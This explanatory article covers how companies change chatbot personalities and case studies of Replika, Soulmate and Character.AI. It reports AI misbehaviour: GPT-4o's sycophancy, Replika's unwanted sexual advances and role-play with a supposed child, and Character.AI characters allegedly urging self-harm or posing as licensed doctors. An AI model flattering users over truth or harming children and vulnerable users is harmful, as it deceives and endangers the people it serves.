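# What companion apps' personality changes teach about changing ChatGPT

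## What gives a chatbot its personality, and how can a company change it overnight?

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in 2022. People who talk to one chatbot for months come to recognise its tone, its warmth, its habits of speech and its willingness to discuss some subjects and not others. These stable traits make up the chatbot's *personality*. Using the word implies nothing about whether the chatbot has a mind. The company that runs the chatbot can alter or withdraw its personality overnight, without changing anything on the user's phone, and some users who depend on it then react as if they had lost someone. This happened after Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app in 2023, and again when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model whose admirers used the hashtag #Keep4o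 to campaign for keeping it. A change that alters or ends a user's continuing relationship with a chatbot is called a *disruption*.

### Where the manner comes from

Every such product runs on a language model, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of the text that follows. Developers first set the weights by training the model on an enormous body of writing. At that stage, the model can continue either a sermon or a shopping list, and it has no consistent personality.

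A chatbot's manner comes mostly from a second round of training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model generates responses to a prompt, the company scores them, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model becomes warmer if warm responses score higher.

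User feedback can make a chatbot *sycophantic*, meaning that it tends to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI trained an April 2025 update to ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and concluded that the clicks had probably helped make it more sycophantic, because users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. Warmth is different from sycophancy, since a kind reply can still tell someone that they are wrong. But approval clicks can reward both, so a company that trains against sycophancy may also lose some warmth.

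The company also writes a system prompt, a set of plain-language instructions that the product puts before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. The company might use it to ask for short answers, forbid flattery or describe a character to play. Even a few lines can considerably change how the chatbot responds. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the April 2025 update first went out with a system message that had unintended effects on the model's behaviour.

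A chatbot's model retains nothing from one message to the next. Each time the user writes, the application sends the model the conversation so far, along with notes from earlier chats and any standing instructions. The notes let the chatbot bring up a sister's birthday months later, and they can also affect its manner. ChatGPT users can choose a style such as "Friendly", but OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* says that a saved preference for serious replies may override it.

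A content filter and a router also determine whether the usual model answers. A content filter is a separate program that checks the user's message, or the model's draft reply, for material the company forbids or considers risky. If it finds any, the product can block the reply, show a fixed text instead or hand the message to a different model. A router chooses between models during normal use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, from August 2025, describes a fast model for most questions, a slower one for hard problems and a router that picks between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and the user's explicit requests. Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller version. A single conversation could therefore pass through several models, each with a slightly different manner.

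### What changes for everyone at once

The weights, the system prompt, the filter and the router all sit on the company's servers, and the app mostly just sends text and displays the reply. The chatbot's name, picture and old messages are separate from the model, so the company can replace the model without changing them. The company can't change a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computer, but few people use chatbots that way. A company can also update a model without renaming it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, all aimed at personality and helpfulness.

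Training a new model takes weeks or months, but a company can put it into service within days. OpenAI began rolling out its April 2025 update on a Thursday and finished on Friday. It had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. To undo the update, staff changed the system prompt late on Sunday night, then spent about 24 hours restoring the earlier version. Like the prompt, filters and routing rules are quick to edit.

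Memory is the exception because each user's store is different and usually survives a change of model. According to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, OpenAI also added settings in December 2025 that let users choose more or less warmth, enthusiasm and emoji. These settings adjust whichever model the company is running, but they don't bring back an older one. That requires *legacy access*, the continued use of an older model after a newer one has become the default. Legacy access ends with the model's *retirement*, its permanent removal from the product. Companies can ease a change of default or a retirement with *transition support*, which is anything they give users to help them manage the change, such as legacy access, an export of their data or help finding other support.

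An invented example shows how different these changes can look to a user. A man has written to the same chatbot most nights for a year. Tonight he types, "My sister hung up on me again. I don't know why I bother with anyone." His usual model replies, "Again? After you drove all that way for her birthday. I'm here. What did she say this time?"

Now suppose the company replaced that model this morning with a less warm one. The new model replies, "I'm sorry the call with your sister went badly, especially after the birthday visit. It may help to wait a day before contacting her. Would you like help drafting a message?" The chatbot still has its memory of the birthday visit and gives sensible advice, but it no longer has the old model's manner.

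Or suppose the company left the warm model's weights unchanged but put a new filter in front of it. The filter flags his second sentence as a possible sign of danger, so his message never reaches the model and he receives a fixed paragraph with a helpline number. For him this is probably the biggest change of all, and he can't tell from the screen which part of the system caused it.

It is not obvious which reply serves him best. If he is in danger, the helpline number may be the right answer. The warm reply would be sycophantic if it also agreed that his sister is worthless and that he needs nobody else.

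A user who perceives that he is no longer talking to the same chatbot after a change is experiencing *identity discontinuity*. The filter case shows that this perception can arise even when the old model is still running. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School on Reddit posts about Replika and ChatGPT. After major updates, users wrote that their chatbot felt "gone" or had become "someone else", although the app still opened and a chatbot still answered to the old name. Grief for someone or something neither clearly present nor clearly gone is called *ambiguous loss*.

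### Companion apps and general-purpose assistants

A *companion app* is a chatbot sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* names Replika, Character.AI, Candy.AI and Nomi.AI. A *general-purpose assistant*, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a chatbot sold for many tasks. People do not always use a chatbot for the purpose it is sold for.

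*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) counted 110 companion platforms but judged that one-sided relationships with general-purpose tools currently dominate. The Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which has more than 75,000 members, is mostly about ChatGPT, according to *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026). That study interviewed 13 people with AI companions and surveyed 43. Participants found the companies' interventions, such as model withdrawals and new guardrails, more disruptive than friends' views or public opinion. The researchers recruited these small groups of committed users largely through companion communities, so the finding is weak evidence about ordinary ChatGPT customers. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, interviewed 30, and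 described the uses of the two kinds of product as overlapping.

When a company changes an assistant's tone, the change affects both people who use it to debug spreadsheets and people who say goodnight to it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default personality can suit them all.

### How many people use chatbots for company

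In September 2026 The Washington Post published a poll under the headline figure of 27 percent. As Newsday carried the story, that is the share of Americans who turn to chatbots with "personal, emotional or social queries". The definition behind the number is much wider than it sounds. According to Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 27 percent of US adult internet users said that they use AI language models and had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes:

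- to amuse or entertain themselves
- to share thoughts and experiences
- to ask for advice on personal matters
- for companionship when lonely
- to discuss their feelings or things on their minds
- to role-play situations they might face
- for romantic chat

Entertainment, the first item on the list, is enough to make someone an "AI companion user", so a person who only asked ChatGPT for limericks in April counts. Rainie and Husser (2026), who ran the poll and published its full tables under the same title, report that 66 percent of the 1,000 people who qualified had used AI for entertainment, 20 percent out of loneliness and 9 percent for romantic chat. Since 27 percent of online adults qualified, about 5 percent of online adults had used AI out of loneliness and 2 percent for romantic chat. Boles repeats the 27 percent as the share using chatbots for "personal matters" and doesn't mention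 entertainment.

Even the same 1,000 people answered differently depending on how the question was worded. When they chose between three descriptions of their relationship with AI, 17 percent picked the one that called it somewhat like a friend or confidante. When asked whether they considered AI a friend, 31 percent said yes, and 42 percent agreed that their interactions with AI were "a kind of friendship".

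Few of them mainly used a companion app. ChatGPT was the most-used product for 54 percent, and Character.AI for 1 percent. Most also appear to use the personality the company set, since only 16 percent had customised their chatbot's personality.

Other polls asked narrower questions. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked US adults, including those who aren't online, what they use chatbots for. Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* asked whether people had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with one. Walter Pasquarelli, an independent researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, surveyed people in the US and UK about both their use of chatbots and their attachment to them, Axios reported in May 2026.

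| Source | Whose answers | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon University | US adult internet users, May 2026 | Any of the seven uses in six months | 27% |
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | The same 5,119 | Using chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Verasight | 1,000 US adults, November 2025 | Ever feeling an emotional or romantic connection | 6% |
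| Axios | US and UK, ages 18 to 34 | Some experience of chatbots for companionship | Nearly 80% |
| Axios | US and UK, ages 25 to 34 | An emotional bond or attachment | Under 10% |

The two Axios figures are compatible, because people can try something without becoming attached to it, and the 25-to-34 group had the highest rate of attachment. Axios gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions, so the 80 percent figure deserves little weight by itself. Autonomy's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) reported a similar figure for Britain, where four in five people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion.

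Survey questions about "companion apps" can also produce misleading answers. In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps*, from May 2026, 35 percent of US adults said they had tried one and 8 percent called themselves frequent users. That is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that 3 percent ever use Character.AI, unless many respondents counted ChatGPT as a companion app.

The polls on attachment agree more closely than their headlines suggest. In the Elon poll, 36 percent of companion users agreed that they felt emotionally connected to at least one chatbot, which comes to about 10 percent of online adults. Verasight's figure is 6 percent and Pasquarelli's is under 10 percent. The three questions differ, but it looks like at most one adult in ten feels some kind of bond with a chatbot, which is still millions of people.

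The companies' data mostly count messages, so they are a poor guide to how many people are involved. OpenAI told the Post that "self-expression", which includes casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection, made up 9 percent of ChatGPT messages in June 2026, more than double its share in August 2024. An earlier OpenAI study, summarised in ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*, put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9 percent. That category looks narrower, so comparing the two figures does not show a trend.

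None of these figures measures *emotional reliance*, meaning dependence on a chatbot for comfort or company to a degree that may crowd out other support. A person can feel attached to a chatbot and still have a full life. The nearest evidence is again from Rainie and Husser. Among their companion users, 38 percent agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI, and 11 percent would generally rather have a conversation with AI than with friends or family. Those are roughly 10 and 3 percent of all online adults. The first figure also reflects a prediction, mostly by people who still had their chatbot when they answered.

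## What happened when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023?

In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, in which a user and a chatbot write a sexual scene together. Many users found their chatbots colder in other ways too.

### How Replika came to sell intimacy

Eugenia Kuyda founded Luka, the San Francisco company that makes Replika. She had earlier built a chatbot from the text messages of a friend who had died in a road accident. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* traces Replika back to that chatbot. Users name their Replika, design its appearance and choose whether it is a friend, a partner, a spouse or a mentor.

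In the early years, people at Luka wrote most of the emotional dialogue by hand. By 2023 a language model was generating 80 to 90 percent of the conversation, according to The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*. Such a model can reply on subjects that no scriptwriter planned, and some users turned the conversation to romance and then sex. Kuyda said the company had considered limiting this years earlier but let it continue because users said romantic conversations helped with loneliness and sadness.

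Replika also made money from intimacy. Reuters reporter Anna Tong wrote in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* that Replika had 2 million users in March 2023, 250,000 of whom paid. A $69.99 annual subscription let users make the chatbot a romantic partner and talk to it by voice. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that the company emphasized sexual role-play once it saw that this could increase subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that Replika had lured anyone with promises of sex and said it had never promised adult content.

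Kuyda's account is hard to reconcile with Replika's advertising, which offered "NSFW pics" and "hot roleplay". A company representative told PC Gamer that one poorly made ad about romance had run for less than two weeks. The magazine's writer, who had noticed the campaign late in 2022, thought this answer played down its size. Whatever Kuyda originally intended, people who subscribed after seeing those ads had good reason to think they were paying for sexual role-play.

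Other users had the opposite complaint. In January 2023, Vice reported that Replikas were making uninvited sexual advances, even in the free version. One man said his chatbot had tried to role-play a rape scene even though he had told it to stop. Luka therefore had a safety problem before any regulator stepped in.

### What the Italian authority ordered

The regulator was Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali. Guido Scorza, a lawyer on its board, had tested Replika by posing as an 11-year-old and asking the chatbot to introduce him to sex. The chatbot went along until the app asked him to pay for a romantic subscription. Rocha (2025) recounts the test in *We Share an Unbreakable Bond*, a study of how Replika users talk about their chatbots.

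The authority issued an urgent order on 2 February 2023. The reasons in Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) were mainly about children. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block people who said they were under age. The authority considered the chatbot's replies to children wholly unsuitable for them. Luka also marketed the app as a way to improve mood and reduce anxiety, which the authority thought increased the risk to emotionally fragile people.

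The other grounds were about data protection law. Luka's privacy policy did not explain how the company used personal data, especially children's. A company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as a contract with the user. Children cannot enter into such a contract under Italian law, so Luka could not rely on one to use their data.

The authority ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy immediately and to report within 20 days what it was doing to comply. Replika can't answer a message without processing it, so Luka blocked the service in Italy. The order did not require Luka to remove erotic role-play, and it applied only to users in Italy.

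### "Let's do something we're both comfortable with"

Within days, users outside Italy found that when they flirted or began a sexual scene, their Replikas avoided the topic or replied "let's change the subject". Some Replikas seemed not to remember who the user was. The sexual "selfies" that Luka had advertised stopped arriving. In some cases, the new filters also reacted to affectionate messages that weren't erotic.

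Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker in Denver, had spent three years with a Replika called Lily Rose and had "married" it in the app. Early in February it started rebuffing him. When users suggested anything sexual, Replikas now answered, "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Butterworth told Tong that Lily Rose was a shell of her former self, and that what broke his heart was that "she knows it".

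The wording helps explain why people took this as a rejection. When a human partner says such a thing, they are uncomfortable, and the person who hears it naturally wonders what they did wrong. The companion replied this way in the middle of an intimate conversation and mentioned no cause outside the relationship. If Luka had sent a notice that it was switching off sexual content for every account, Butterworth would have known that the decision was the company's and had nothing to do with him. The blogger giovanh (2023) wrote in *Replika your money or your wife* that Luka had done more than ban a feature, because it had pushed a software update to people's wives and companions.

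Rocha's study gives some support to this explanation. Replika combined text from a generative model, which picked up the user's typing style, with prewritten lines that certain words could trigger. Rocha read posts in a Reddit forum with 79,000 members, where experienced users taught one another to spot the prewritten lines by their stiffer, sometimes legalistic tone. Those users called the lines "nanny messages" and blamed Luka for them. They advised others not to scold their Replikas, and one user reassured a Replika that the messages were not her fault.

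Users who recognised that the words came from the company could excuse the companion, but they still mourned it, often calling it "lobotomized". A clear notice would probably have kept some users from feeling rejected without preventing the loss. This is an inference from public posts, since Rocha did not compare users who received an explanation with users who didn't.

The filters were also erratic. When Vice's reporters tested a Replika in mid-February, it mostly deflected sexual requests on Tuesday and suggested a make-out session on Wednesday. Luka later said it had found and fixed several bugs. Weeks afterwards, Butterworth still saw glimpses of the old Lily Rose before the chatbot turned cold again, so he could not easily conclude that the old version was gone for good.

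### Silence, then confirmation

Luka published no notice of the removal. In a Reddit post in February, Kuyda mentioned "additional safety measures and filters" but did not say what they blocked. Users learned of the removal from the administrator of a Facebook group, who said that Luka had confirmed the end of erotic role-play. One user complained in an open letter to the company that everyone was "speculating in the dark".

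Many members of the Replika forum on Reddit were struggling, so its moderators, who did not work for Luka, posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. The links do not show how many people were in danger, and researchers tried to measure the distress only later. Users also left many one-star reviews, and some received refunds.

Kuyda confirmed the filters in an interview with Vice on 17 February, about two weeks after users first noticed them. She said Replika's purpose had always been friendship and that Luka could not make unfiltered models safe for everyone. In March she told Tong the company wanted to draw the line at "PG-13 romance", meaning what would be suitable in a film for teenagers. At that stage the company insisted it would not reverse the change.

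### Who got the feature back

Kuyda reversed course on Friday 24 March. In posts on Facebook and Reddit, she acknowledged that the abrupt change was "incredibly hurtful" and that the only remedy was to give people their partners back exactly as they had been. Anyone who had signed up before 1 February 2023 could now switch to the January version in the app's settings, according to *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, a Reuters story carried by Inquirer. Later customers did not get the option.

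Press reports disagreed about whether the restored version of Replika allowed erotic role-play. Business Insider's *An AI company brought back a feature to restore their chatbot's 'personalities'* (2023) first said that erotic role-play was back, but was later corrected because Kuyda had said that Replika would "continue to not support any erotic content". Reuters and Vice's Motherboard reported that the restored version did allow it. Butterworth switched Lily Rose back and said that the chatbot was immediately sexual again.

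On 31 March 2023, Luka wrote to the Italian data protection authority that it had limited sexual conversations to users who were active on 1 February and made them unavailable to new ones. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the authority's final decision in the case, summarises that letter and several others. Kuyda's statement to Business Insider is consistent with the letter if she meant that Luka would not develop erotic content further or offer it to new customers.

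| User | From early February 2023 | After 24 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside Italy, joined before 1 February | Filters blocked erotic role-play | Could switch back to the January version |
| Outside Italy, joined later | Filters blocked erotic role-play | No option to switch |
| In Italy | No access to Replika at all | Still no access; in June Luka promised that the service would return without sexual chat |

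The restoration was a form of legacy access. The day after the announcement, Kuyda said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back. That doesn't show that few people cared, because users had had about a day to hear the news, and the eligible group appears to have included everyone with an older account, even people who had never used the chatbot for romance or no longer opened the app. If the group was close to Replika's 2 million users, 2 percent of it would be 40,000 people.

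Butterworth was delighted, but he now worried that Lily Rose might become an obsolete model that the developers forgot about.

New customers who wanted romance would have to wait for a separate app, which Luka planned to build with relationship experts and psychologists. By July, Kuyda was predicting that the stigma of dating a chatbot would fade (Kahn, 2023).

### How much of this was Italy's doing?

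The Italian order explains why people in Italy lost Replika, but not why adult subscribers elsewhere lost erotic role-play. Luka could have blocked Italy, added an age check and left existing adult customers in other countries as they were. It chose to filter everyone, though the March restoration showed that it could treat older accounts differently from new ones.

Kuyda said the filters were unrelated to the order and had been in preparation long before it. The Decoder still considered the connection obvious, because Italy's ruling could have spread across Europe under the EU's data protection law, with fines in the tens of millions. The timing supports that suspicion, but the complaints about unwanted advances had already given Luka a separate reason to act.

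Luka's letter of 31 March makes Kuyda's denial harder to accept. Luka listed the limit on sexual conversations among the steps it had taken with regard to the authority's order, about two weeks after Reuters published her statement that the two were unrelated. The letter doesn't prove that the order led to the limit, because a company asking a regulator to lift a ban will mention anything that might help.

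The authority never required the removal afterwards either. On 22 June 2023 it suspended the ban on six conditions:

- an updated privacy policy
- an age check at registration
- a waiting period to stop children from trying again with a different birth date
- an easy way for users to exercise their data rights
- a plan for keeping out under-18s
- a plan for letting users report inappropriate content

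None of these conditions prohibited Replika from having sexual conversations with adults. A week earlier, Luka had offered to leave such conversations out of the Italian version.

In May 2025 Garante privacy announced that it had fined Luka 5 million euros. The authority found that in February 2023 the company had not identified a legal basis for using personal data, had given users inadequate information and had not checked their ages. It also found that the newer age check was easy to evade. A child who had registered with a false birth date could later enter the real one and keep the account, and the waiting period did not work in a private browsing window. The fine did not concern how Luka treated the adults whose companions it had changed.

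Luka has appealed, and in May 2026 the authority's website still listed the appeal as pending. The authority has also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model. A ruling in another case may help the company. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled an order the same authority had made against OpenAI, on jurisdiction alone, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). Luka has argued that the Dutch regulator should handle its case because the company has an office in the Netherlands. The Italian authority rejected this because Luka had not named any Dutch company or supplied documents showing that one existed.

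### Soulmate, an announced ending

Later in 2023, the developer of another companion app, Soulmate, shut it down permanently. Users knew beforehand, and some held digital funerals, according to *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026). Replika's users, by contrast, had no warning. Their companions were still there but behaved differently, and it was unclear whether the old ones would return.

Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, surveyed 58 Soulmate users in the days before and after the app shut down. They answered open-ended questions about the loss, the decisions they were making and how they were coping. Banks looked for patterns in their answers rather than starting with a fixed set of categories.

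Users understood the ending as a company deleting software, as someone leaving, or as a death. Most of the 58 saw it as a death, either metaphorically or literally. A few people said they were disappointed and others were deeply distraught, Syracuse University reports. Many turned to forums where other users understood what they had lost. Banks warned that people may go through deep grief without support if those around them don't recognise the loss as real.

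Unlike Replika's users, these users had advance notice, which gave them time to prepare for the closure. They often did so together with the companion in their remaining conversations. Most also coped by saving the companion's persona to recreate it on another platform. The recreated companion's manner may differ, though, because it runs on a different model.

Banks's study can't show that an announced ending hurts less than an unannounced change. It is a descriptive study of 58 people who chose to answer, with no comparison group, and it covers only the days around the shutdown. Many of the respondents were grieving despite the warning.

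## What happened when Character.AI restricted and then ended teenagers' chats?

In November 2025, after several families had sued over harm to their children, Character.AI stopped under-18s from chatting with its characters at all. The company gave them four weeks' notice and set a daily time limit that shrank as the date approached. This went further than Luka's change to Replika, which changed what adult users could do with their companions but didn't end their chats.

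Character.AI is a companion app with a very large number of characters. Users write their own, giving each one a personality and a backstory, or choose from those other people have made. Two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in November 2021. According to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, the company markets the app as "AI that feels alive".

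### What the families alleged

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders earlier that year. According to Newser's *Google to Settle Suit Alleging Chatbot Pushed Teen to Suicide*, she alleged that a chatbot had pulled her son into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his death. The chatbot played a character from *Game of Thrones*.

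Two families in Texas brought another suit, over children aged 11 and 17. It alleged that a chatbot had told one of the children to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

These are allegations. A chat log can show what the chatbot wrote to Setzer, but a court deciding whether the messages caused his death would also have to consider the rest of his life. He had been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

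No court decided that question in Garcia's case, because the two sides agreed to settle in January 2026. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, KEYT reported. The filings contained no admission of liability, and the parties did not disclose the terms (Fortune, 2026). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. By October, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described the suit as settled.

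Pennsylvania also sued Character.AI because characters on its app had claimed to be licensed medical professionals, 404 Media reported. In early December 2026 the company still faced private lawsuits and investigations by US states and international regulators, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). It had filed for bankruptcy in October and was seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, in the words of its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). After such a sale, people with claims generally have to seek payment from the bankrupt company instead of the buyer.

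### From filters to a ban

Character.AI's users were already complaining in 2024 that characters' personalities had changed. 404 Media's *No Bot is Themselves Anymore* describes posts in which users told one another that characters had become curt, did not respond to romantic role-play and seemed less clever. The posts show that people noticed a change, but not what caused it.

On the day Garcia sued, the company introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. In 2024, the company released a separate, more restricted version for teenagers. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes other measures from this period. The app showed a link to a suicide-prevention line if a conversation touched on suicide or self-harm, and it gave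 all users a reminder after an hour of chatting. The company also planned controls that would show parents how long their children spent on the app and which characters they talked to most.

A separate version for teenagers protects only the teenagers the company can identify. According to a guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, users typed in their own date of birth and could easily enter a false one. Telling a character one's age did not necessarily help either. Nolan writes that in October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter after she said she was a child. The reporter was an adult running a test, so this doesn't show how often children had such conversations. Character.AI later took the chatbot down.

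On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that under-18s would lose "open-ended" chat by 25 November. This is the ordinary kind of chat, in which the user can write anything and the character replies, often with a question that keeps the conversation going. The company said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators. The US Federal Trade Commission was then investigating how chatbots from seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, affected children. Families have also sued both companies.

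Character.AI said in a press release that one of its concerns was that open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Until then, the company had mostly tried to block particular kinds of reply. If the risk comes from the continuing conversation itself, better filters can't remove it.

Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, explained the decision to TechCrunch in an interview reproduced by CCStartup. He said the company was trying to turn itself from an "AI companion" into a "role-playing platform", and a character that acted as a conversational partner or friend no longer fitted that aim. Wired had earlier asked him whether his own young child might bond with a chatbot. Futurism quotes him as replying that the app clearly described the chats as role-play and entertainment, so users would not mistake a character for an actual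 companion. That defence is hard to reconcile with the ban, because if the labels had worked so well, the company would have had much less reason to worry about perfectly filtered conversations.

### The four weeks

Character.AI first limited accounts registered to minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day. It told Fortune that the limit would "ramp down" in the following weeks but did not give a schedule. According to a Mashable report that CCStartup also carries, the company notified users in the app and apologised to teenagers in a blog post.

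Meanwhile the company looked for minors who had registered as adults. It planned to estimate users' ages from their conversations, other activity on the app and connected social media accounts, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* adds that the company also considered the type of character a user chose to talk to. Until the cut-off, the company would send anyone it flagged as under age to the teenage version, according to Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025).

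The company also planned to use outside services such as Persona, which verifies people's identities. TechBriefly (2025) reported that the company might ask for a face scan or a government ID if those methods weren't enough. A system that guesses age from behaviour will miss some teenagers and wrongly flag some adults because of how they write. Those adults may then have to show an ID to keep talking to their companions.

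SiliconANGLE put the number affected at about 10 percent of 20 million users, or roughly 2 million people. Anand's figure was under 10 percent, but he based it on the ages users reported, so it leaves out children who entered a false date of birth.

Character.AI began removing chat for under-18s on 24 November, first in the US, then in other countries, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*, a report from that week, says under-18s could no longer chat with the characters from Tuesday 25 November. They could still read their old conversations and use the app's feed and its picture and video tools.

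Teenagers also got a new format called Stories. A teenager picks two or three characters and a genre, then writes a premise or has the AI write one. TechYes' *Character ai stories launch teens* explains that the app then produces an illustrated story, stopping frequently to let the user choose what happens next. Character.AI offered Stories as a way for teenagers to keep engaging with their favourite characters.

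Stories is a reasonable substitute for teenagers who used the app to make up adventures, but a poor one for those who used it for company. A teenager can put a favourite character into a story about a quarrel between sisters, but can't talk to the character about her own sister for as long as she likes. The character's name, picture and old chats are still there, so a teenager who was attached to the character could well experience ambiguous loss. This is a guess based on how the format works, and researchers have not measured it in these users.

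### How people responded

Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child-safety advocates praised the ban, but that the announcement raised questions about how the company would check ages. Common Sense Media, an American group that assesses media for children, had concluded that companion chatbots pose unacceptable risks to under-18s. One of its concerns was that attachment to a chatbot could interfere with a teenager's human relationships. Its assessment of Character.AI also said that the app might help with loneliness, though the group thought the evidence for this was shaky, and that a companion that doesn't judge could give teenagers a safe place to talk about some subjects.

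The most useful criticism came from Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the plaintiffs. She told Fortune that the ban was a "good first step", but that the company had not addressed the possible psychological impact of "suddenly disabling access" for young people who had become emotionally dependent on its product. She also pointed out that the features that encourage dependence remained, and that they affect adults too.

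Jain's two points conflict in practice. If teenagers have become as dependent as the lawsuits allege, the company has a stronger reason to end the chats but must also take more care over how it ends them. The company gave four weeks' notice, so "suddenly" is a little unfair, but a month is short for someone who has talked to the same character every day for a year.

Much of the press coverage quoted executives, lawyers and campaigners, so it is a poor guide to what the teenagers themselves thought. It is also unclear what they did next. Some may have moved to other chatbots, passed as adults or lost interest, but the company's later announcements about its bankruptcy and sale include no figures for any of these.

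The available evidence on whether children evaded the ban is indirect. The Hwb guide shows that lying about one's age was easy before the ban took effect. Almost a year after the ban, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale of the company would have to address child safety and age checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states evidently did not consider the problem solved, but their notice contained allegations and no estimate of how many children were getting past the age checks.

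A teenager could easily have moved to another app and tried to recreate a character there, as Soulmate users did, by copying a few old chats into the new chatbot. If many did, the ban may have moved some of the risk to products with fewer safeguards. Nobody can tell from the company's usage figures, because teenage chats would fall by the same amount whether teenagers stopped or went elsewhere.

### What a shrinking time limit can do

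The phase-out avoided some of what went wrong at Replika. Character.AI announced the change in advance, gave a date and took responsibility for the decision. Teenagers who read the notice had less reason than Replika's users to feel that their companion had rejected them.

Tapering the time limit probably did less to ease teenagers off the chats than it seems. A teenager who chatted for five hours a day would have lost three hours on the day the limit began. One who chatted for half an hour before bed would have noticed no difference until the limit fell below thirty minutes, so her chats may have ended almost as abruptly as they would have without a taper. She may also have been more attached than the heavier user, since emotional reliance depends on what the chatbot does for someone as well as on how long they use it.

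Some teenagers got less than the full four weeks. A 15-year-old who had registered as a 20-year-old could carry on as usual until the company flagged her account. She would have had five days left if that happened on 20 November, and none if it happened in December.

The taper gave teenagers no say in the outcome. Someone who cuts down on a habit by choice can slow the pace or keep a little of it, but these users could do neither. This was deliberate, because the company had decided that even a small amount of open-ended chat was unsuitable for them. A taper of this kind can give people time to say goodbye, save what they want to keep and find other company, but it can't make the ending feel like their own decision. Whether Character.AI's taper reduced distress is unknown. The company put teenagers on much the same timetable, so even a good survey of them would not have shown whether two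 weeks or six months would have been better.

Older teenagers could presumably return to open-ended chat when they turned 18. Those who did so in the summer of 2026 would have found their characters running on a different model.

### PipSqueak 2

On 28 April 2026 Character.AI announced a new default model for free accounts, PipSqueak 2, which it said would keep characters more consistent and remember more. Until then users could choose among several "chat styles", such as Roar and Meow. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the company retired some styles immediately, including Roar, and moved others to a "Legacy" menu until about 8 May. Character.AI also switched existing chats to the latest style.

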